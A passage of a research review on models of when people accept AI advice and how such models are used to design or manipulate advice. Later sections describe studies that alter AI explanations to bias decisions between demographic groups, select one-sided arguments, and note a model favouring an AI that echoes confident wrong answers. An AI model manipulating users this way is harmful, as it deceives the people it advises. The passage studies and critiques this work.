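At the end of the experiment, everyone took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Li and colleagues called people who solved all three reflective, those who solved none intuitive, and the rest moderately reflective. They then refitted the nudges using all of each person's decisions and compared the sizes of the nudges.

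Immediate advice and delayed advice that agreed with a person's first answer both moved reflective people towards the AI more than they moved intuitive or moderately reflective people. When delayed advice contradicted the first answer, the groups did not differ significantly. Explanations had a larger effect on intuitive people than on moderately reflective ones. The paper's introduction also contrasts intuitive with reflective people on this point, but that difference was not statistically significant.

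Li and colleagues suggest that reflective people noticed how accurate the AI was, but without feedback these people could compare its answers only with their own. A simpler possibility is that reflective people were better at the task. The model assumes that everyone starts from the same distribution of unaided judgements. Someone who judges diabetes better than average will agree more often with an AI that is usually right, and the model will count that extra agreement as influence. The results for delayed advice fit this explanation. The clearest evidence of influence is a person giving up their own answer for the AI's, and the groups were alike in this respect.

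Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, had already found a way to separate influence from agreement without asking for a first answer to each case. Their 60 subjects sorted distorted images into 16 categories, alternating between runs of 48 images with AI advice and runs of 16 without it. The unaided runs allowed the researchers to estimate each person's ability and each image's difficulty, and from these the chance *p* that the person would have classified an image correctly alone. Their model assumes that people keep an answer the AI agrees with, and switch to the AI's answer with probability *q* if it differs from theirs. When the AI is right, the chance of a right final answer is then

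p + (1 − p)q.

If a person is right 60% of the time alone and 84% of the time with correct advice, q must be 0.6.

To check the method, Tejeda and colleagues had 75 other people answer before seeing the advice, so they could count the switches. In both the inferred and observed rates, people switched more when they were less confident, when the AI was more confident, and when the AI was more accurate. The rates did not match exactly, and Boidot, a researcher at the French naval academy, argues that the model's table of switching rates needs refinement to account for some unexpected results. Even so, if each person had judged a few cases without AI, Li and colleagues could have checked whether their reflective subjects were more easily influenced or just better at spotting diabetes.

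### A mixture of types

Later in 2024, Yin and three co-authors modelled individual differences in another way. In *Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues, 2024), they assume that a population contains a few types of decision maker, each with its own version of the cost-benefit model. Each type has its own logistic model of independent judgement and averages that judgement with the AI's confidence. The types also differ in β, here the perceived penalty for a wrong decision, and in δ, their sensitivity to differences in value.

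Nobody knows which type made each decision, so Lu and colleagues fit the types with expectation-maximization and choose the number of types with the same kind of criterion as in the trust model.

The types describe decisions rather than people, so one person can behave like different types on different cases. To predict a new decision, Lu and colleagues find similar cases in the training data and assume a similar mixture of types. The procedure they describe does not use the person's earlier decisions. Despite its purpose, it therefore cannot distinguish between two people who see the same case and recommendation, and neither could the 2022 model. The nudge model can, because it is fitted to each person separately.

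Lu and colleagues evaluated their model on the loan data from 2022, the diabetes data and another group's data on predicting incomes. They trained it on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. It had the best negative log-likelihood and F1 score on all three. On loans, its negative log-likelihood was 0.491, against 0.515 for logistic regression and 0.542 for a version of the cost-benefit model. It had the highest accuracy only on diabetes. Standard methods were slightly more accurate on loans (0.646 against 0.632) and incomes (0.826 against 0.805).

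The log-likelihoods for diabetes are suspect. Five of them, including the new model's 0.413, match the scores for delayed advice in *Decoding AI's Nudge* to three decimal places, even though two of the five methods are different and the two papers divide the data differently. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and these scores should not count as evidence for the model until someone explains the match. The accuracies in the two papers differ, and the results on loans and incomes do not have this problem.

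The table shows the types that Lu and colleagues found. The last column combines δ and β as in the 2022 formula for the log-odds of accepting, δ(1 + β)(2w − 1), where w is the person's belief in the AI's recommendation.

| Task | Type | Share | Perceived penalty β | Sensitivity δ | δ(1 + β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | I | 26% | 0.81 | 2.41 | 4.4 |
| Diabetes | II | 74% | 0.92 | 4.72 | 9.1 |
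| Loans | I | 29% | 0.44 | 3.24 | 4.7 |
| Loans | II | 38% | 0.52 | 4.73 | 7.2 |
| Loans | III | 33% | 0.66 | 7.25 | 12.0 |
| Incomes | I | 13% | 0.61 | 1.83 | 2.9 |
| Incomes | II | 87% | 0.93 | 4.40 | 8.5 |

In each task, types with a larger perceived penalty (β) are also more sensitive to differences in value (δ). Lu and colleagues infer that people who dislike errors more think more analytically. But if their model values the two actions as the 2022 model did, β and δ affect the choice only through δ(1 + β), and data on acceptance cannot separate them. The model also keeps β between 0 and 1, although one group in the loan experiment lost twice as much for a wrong answer as it gained for a right one. A safer conclusion is that decisions vary in how closely they follow the person's belief in the AI.

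Lu and colleagues also describe type I as more trusting because it accepts more often when belief in the AI is below one half. With the combined values for diabetes, a belief of 0.4 gives a 30% chance of acceptance for type I and 14% for type II. At a belief of 0.6, the chances are 70% for type I and 86% for type II, so type I looks less consistent than type II rather than more trusting.

The most practical result of *Mix and Match* is that its model can infer people's independent judgement from AI-assisted decisions alone. The 2022 model had to learn it from a separate pilot study. Lu and colleagues tested these inferences against people's unaided answers to the loan and diabetes cases. The inferences were nearly as accurate as those of a model trained on such answers, and more accurate when that model had few answers to learn from.

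### Who relies on AI

Both 2024 models infer differences between people from their decisions. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) instead measured these differences with a questionnaire on vigilance (gathering information carefully before deciding), hypervigilance (deciding in an anxious rush) and buckpassing (leaving decisions to others). Their 810 volunteers judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths, and could choose to see ChatGPT's answer and then its explanation.

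People who scored high on buckpassing looked at the AI's answer for 33% of statements, compared with 25% for those who scored low. Buckpassers also reported relying on the AI more and spent less time on its explanations, about 0.4 seconds less for each point on a 12-point scale. Vigilant people spent longer on the explanations but were neither more nor less likely to look at the AI's answer. The study measured reliance by whether people looked at the AI's answer and how much they said they depended on it, so the results do not directly show who accepts advice.

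The effects were also small. The link between buckpassing and looking at the answer was not quite significant (p = 0.06) after Mei and colleagues controlled for age, education, nutrition knowledge and opinion of AI. The three decision-making patterns together explained only 0.6% of the variation in whether people looked. Adding the model's random effects, which allow for unexplained differences such as those between participants, raised the figure to 47%. People appear to differ a great deal in how they use AI, in ways this questionnaire mostly misses. This is a reason to learn from each person's behaviour, as the nudge model does.

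When the AI was wrong, people who looked at its answer were right 23% of the time, compared with 57% for those who did not. When the AI was right, the figures were 90% and 84%. Some of the 34-point gap may be because people looked when they were unsure, but it is large enough that it is important to know who follows bad advice.

Newer evidence on that question points the opposite way from the diabetes experiment, in which immediate advice swayed reflective people most. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, with an AI that was sometimes wrong. They found that people who enjoyed effortful thinking less and scored lower on reasoning ability deferred to the AI more. The tasks may explain the difference. A careful person can check the answer to a puzzle and catch the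 AI's mistake, but a layperson cannot check a diabetes prediction in the same way, and following an AI that is right 87% of the time is usually sensible. If so, a nudge fitted to how a person responds to AI on one task may not suit how they respond on another.

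## Using the models to design advice and to manipulate it (2023 to 2026)

A model that predicts when people accept advice can also help developers design that advice. Developers usually train an AI to be right as often as possible on its own, but correct advice doesn't help when people ignore it. In *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024) instead trained a "behaviour-aware" AI to improve people's final decisions, using a model of when they accept its advice.

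### Training for the cases where people follow the AI

Their model of the person is simpler than any of Yin's earlier ones. The person has a self-confidence, C, and a threshold. If C is above the threshold, they keep their own answer, and otherwise they accept the AI's. The threshold varies between people and occasions, so let F(C) be the probability that it lies below C. The expected loss on a case is then

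F(C) × loss from the person's answer + (1 − F(C)) × loss from the AI's answer.

Training the AI cannot change the first term, so the developer minimises the total by multiplying the AI's loss on each training case by 1 − F(C), the chance that the person will follow the AI. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this weight is 1 − C. A case on which people are 90% confident then has a weight of 0.1, and one on which they are 40% confident has a weight of 0.6.

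The weights depend on people's confidence, not their accuracy, because someone who is confidently wrong will ignore good advice. Mahmood and colleagues contrast this with Bansal and colleagues (2021), who also trained an AI to benefit the team but assumed that people are rational and equally accurate on every case. The threshold rule is an assumption based on evidence that unsure people accept advice more often. The researchers did not fit it to data, and it ignores the AI's confidence and anything the person has learned about the AI.

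They first tried the method on 100,000 invented college applicants, with simulated people who were usually 90% accurate on one group and 60% on another. The simulated teams did best when the training weights matched the true distribution of thresholds. Mismatched weights still beat standard training in most cases, and 1 − C was a good default weight. The gain was largest when people and the standard AI were good at the same cases, because the standard AI then did little to offset people's weaknesses. All the simulated people followed the threshold rule, so these simulations tested the training method but not the rule.

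The test with real people used photographs of five everyday objects, such as golf balls and parachutes, and five kinds of dog that are hard to tell apart. In a pilot study, people classified 500 of the training images without help. Mahmood and colleagues treated agreement among these people as a measure of self-confidence and trained a neural network to predict it for the other images. In the main experiment, 130 people classified 18 images each, with advice from either a standard AI or one trained with weights of 1 − C.

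| Accuracy | People alone (pilot) | Standard AI alone | Behaviour-aware AI alone | Team with standard AI | Team with behaviour-aware AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All images | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

Team accuracy was seven points higher with the behaviour-aware AI, although that AI was less accurate on its own. Most of the gain came from the dogs, where ten extra points of AI accuracy became nine extra points of team accuracy. On objects the AI was 23 points worse, yet the team did no worse, so people must have rejected much of the bad advice. (The paper's text calls the four-point rise on objects insignificant, while its table marks it as significant.)

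This is good evidence that even a crude model of reliance can improve real decisions, at least when people and the AI are about equally capable. The researchers stopped training both AIs at about 65% accuracy, close to what people achieved alone, because, they explain, a fully trained AI would have been extremely accurate on these images and left people little to contribute.

### When disagreement costs trust

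An AI trained this way will often contradict people on cases where they feel sure. Lu and Yin's 2021 experiments suggest this is risky, because people relied less on an AI that had disagreed with their confident answers. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, added this effect to the threshold model. People in the model still keep their own answer when they are confident, but when unsure they now follow the AI only with probability 1 − A, where A is the share of confident cases on which the AI disagrees with them.

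If the person's error rate on unsure cases is e_H and the AI's is e_AI, the team's error rate on those cases is

(1 − A)e_AI + A·e_H.

Suppose people are wrong on 40% of the cases they are unsure about. If an AI is wrong on only 10% of those cases but disagrees with people on 40% of the cases they are confident about, people follow its advice on 60% of the unsure cases, and the team's error rate on them is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.22. If an AI is wrong on 15% of the unsure cases but disagrees on only 5% of the confident ones, people follow its advice on 95% of the unsure cases, and the error rate is 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 0.16. The team does better with the second AI, even though it is less accurate on the unsure cases, because people follow its advice more often.

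Each point of disagreement adds e_H − e_AI to the error, so disagreement adds more error the better the AI is on cases where people are unsure. The increase is the same whether the AI or the person is right. In this model, an AI that corrects a confident mistake doesn't improve the result on that case and loses influence on other cases, so the best policy is to repeat people's confident answers even when they are wrong. That would be a poor policy if confident people sometimes accepted corrections. Kovach and colleagues found that confident people do move at least somewhat towards an AI that contradicts them.

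Amin and colleagues did not estimate the formula from data. The formula also leaves out information about the AI's accuracy, although in Lu and Yin's second experiment, earlier agreement stopped affecting reliance once people knew how accurate the AI was.

### Switching between two AIs

Under the model, an AI has two goals: to match people's answers when they are confident and to be right when they are unsure. Training a single AI for one goal can make it worse at the other, so Amin and colleagues train one AI for each and show the person the recommendation from whichever is more confident. The first AI's confidence is its estimate of the chance that it matches the person's answer, and the second's is its estimate of the chance that it is right. The system can therefore choose between them without knowing how confident the person is.

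The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the two AIs together have a lower loss than the best single AI by at least

κμp(1 − p)D² / 2.

Here p is the share of confident cases, κ is 2α − 1 (where α is people's accuracy on those cases), D is the distance between the two AIs' parameters, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises as an AI's parameters move away from their best values. The gain is largest when the two goals require very different AIs and both kinds of case are common. However, the proof applies to a weighted sum of the two goals, not to the team's error. It also depends on the single AI having a restricted form, such as logistic regression, because a single AI flexible enough to learn the two-AI system's rule for turning cases into recommendations would do just as well.

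Amin and colleagues tested the system on the same collection of objects and dogs. The table shows their results.

| | AI alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| AI trained to match confident people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| AI trained for unsure cases | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single behaviour-aware AI, trained on the new formula | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two AIs, chosen by the AIs' own confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |
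| Two AIs, chosen by the person's confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |

The paper reports relative gains of up to 9% (6.0 percentage points) over the standard AI and 6% (4.2 percentage points) over the behaviour-aware AI.

Amin and colleagues tested the system on simulated users, not real people. They generated each user's answers from the errors in the 2024 pilot study, drew each threshold at random between 0.6 and 0.8, and applied the new formula to determine when the user followed the AI. The result shows how well the system would work if people behaved as the formula assumes.

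One comparison gives some reason to doubt that they do. The AI trained for unsure cases uses nearly the same method as the behaviour-aware AI of 2024, but it beats the standard AI by less than one point in the simulation, whereas the 2024 AI gained seven points with real people. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained their AIs separately, but it suggests that the formula exaggerates the harm from disagreement, at least over 18 images.

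Some of the two-AI system's advantage may also come from its being more accurate on its own. It is right almost 13 percentage points more often than the standard AI, whose training the researchers again stopped early. They did not compare it with an equally accurate standard AI, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on adapting to people.

### Choosing which arguments to show

A designer can also keep the AI's recommendation the same and change what people read about it. In *From Text to Trust*, which Yin co-authored, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked the language model GPT-4 to comment on each fact in a case, for instance that ten years of education makes an income above $50,000 less likely. GPT-4 had no access to the workings of the AI that made the recommendation, so its comments are possible arguments, not the AI's actual reasons.

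In a first experiment, 134 people predicted incomes and 150 predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Showing them all the analyses, or a random selection one at a time, did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the AI.

Li and colleagues then used the data from the random selections to model how each analysis affects a decision. As in the 2023 trust model, an unseen state changes step by step, but here the steps occur within a single case. The state starts from the facts and the recommendation, then changes after each analysis and the person's response to it (agree or disagree). The final state determines the person's decision. The model predicted people's decisions with an accuracy of 0.74 for those about incomes and 0.71 for those about reoffending.

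To choose an analysis, the algorithm needs a target answer. The researchers obtained one by predicting the person's independent judgement and combining it statistically with the AI's recommendation. The value of showing an analysis is

ln(chance of the target answer afterwards / chance of it before).

An analysis that raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.6 is thus worth about 0.18. The algorithm also considers the expected gain from later analyses and stops when showing more of them would not help.

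A second experiment compared this algorithm with several alternatives, using 447 people for the income task and 397 for the reoffending task. On incomes, people who saw the algorithm's selections were significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's recommendation. On reoffending, they were more accurate than people who saw other selections of analyses, but the researchers report no significant gain over showing no analysis. In both tasks, people who saw the algorithm's selections accepted fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations, but they did not reject significantly fewer of its correct ones than other people who had AI help.

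The algorithm also showed fewer analyses, about three per income case compared with nearly five for random selection. To check whether showing fewer explained its success, the researchers ran another experiment in which every group saw about the same number. The algorithm's group was still more accurate, so the choice of analyses mattered.

The method succeeded largely by presenting one side. On incomes, 64% of the analyses it showed supported the AI's recommendation when that recommendation was the target answer, compared with 11% when it was not. On reoffending, the figures were 69% and 15%. People made better decisions because the target was usually a good one, and Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to steer people toward a worse one.

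### Altered explanations

In 2023, Yin and three co-authors examined how attacks on an AI could reduce people's trust in it and their reliance on it. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin tested whether they could use a model of human behaviour to alter an AI's explanations and so steer people's decisions.

The study covered four tasks: predicting incomes, predicting reoffending, spotting biased text and spotting toxic text. The explanations were scores for how much each fact or word contributed to the AI's recommendation. Li and Yin fitted their model to the decisions of 272 people, then recruited 1,189 for the main experiments. Some saw explanations from one of two standard methods, and others saw explanations that had been altered without changing the AI's recommendations.

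In the harmful version, Li and Yin altered explanations to make people treat groups unequally, for example by favouring men over women when predicting incomes and white over Black defendants when predicting reoffending. They measured the gaps between groups in wrong "yes" answers and in wrong "no" answers. The altered explanations significantly increased only the first gap for incomes and reoffending, and only the second for biased text. For toxic text, the effect was marginal (p < 0.1).

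The helpful version was meant to steer people towards a target answer, calculated much as it was in *From Text to Trust*. Accuracy rose significantly in every task except the toxic text one, where people given ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong with the explanations. Their evidence is that people rated altered and ordinary explanations about equally for qualities such as usefulness and transparency. But they did not ask people whether they suspected tampering, and each person saw only one kind of explanation, so no one could compare the two. The ratings show that the alterations did not make the explanations noticeably less satisfying, but they do not measure how many people would detect the alterations if warned.

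### Predicted reliance and appropriate reliance

Both versions of that study could use the same model of behaviour because the target was set outside the model. The model predicts only whether people will accept a recommendation, so whether they should accept it has to be judged separately.

Researchers often call reliance appropriate when people accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones, and *From Text to Trust* measured it this way. This standard judges decisions by their outcomes, so accepting advice that is 90% likely to be right counts as a mistake whenever the advice turns out to be wrong, even though the decision was sensible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with a rational decision maker who has the same information and chooses between the person's independent judgement and the AI's recommendation.

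Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. People can lose accuracy by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it at a suitable rate but on the wrong cases. To separate these losses, they calculate how well a rational decision maker would do if forced to follow the AI as often as people do.

Suppose that always following the better of the person and the AI gives 70% accuracy, and choosing rationally case by case gives 80%. People reach 72%, and a rational decision maker with their reliance level would reach 78%. People lose eight points, two from the wrong level of reliance and six from choosing the wrong cases. Telling them to trust the AI more or less would therefore help them less than helping them recognise when it is likely to be wrong. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern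 when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions. People had relied on the AI too much, but most of their loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

The 2026 formula cannot represent this kind of error well, because when people are unsure, it gives them the same probability of following the AI whether the advice is good or bad. Even a perfect prediction of how often people accept advice would not show how well they tell good advice from bad.

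The framework also sets a minimum standard for a team: it must beat the better of the person and the AI working alone. In the 2024 image experiment, the team with the behaviour-aware AI met this standard, with 75% accuracy compared with 67% for the AI alone and about 66% for people alone. The team with the standard AI did not, reaching 68% when the AI alone reached 73%. The two-AI system also falls short in its simulation, where the team is right 75.1% of the time and the system alone 82.6%, so the simulated people would have done better by accepting every recommendation.
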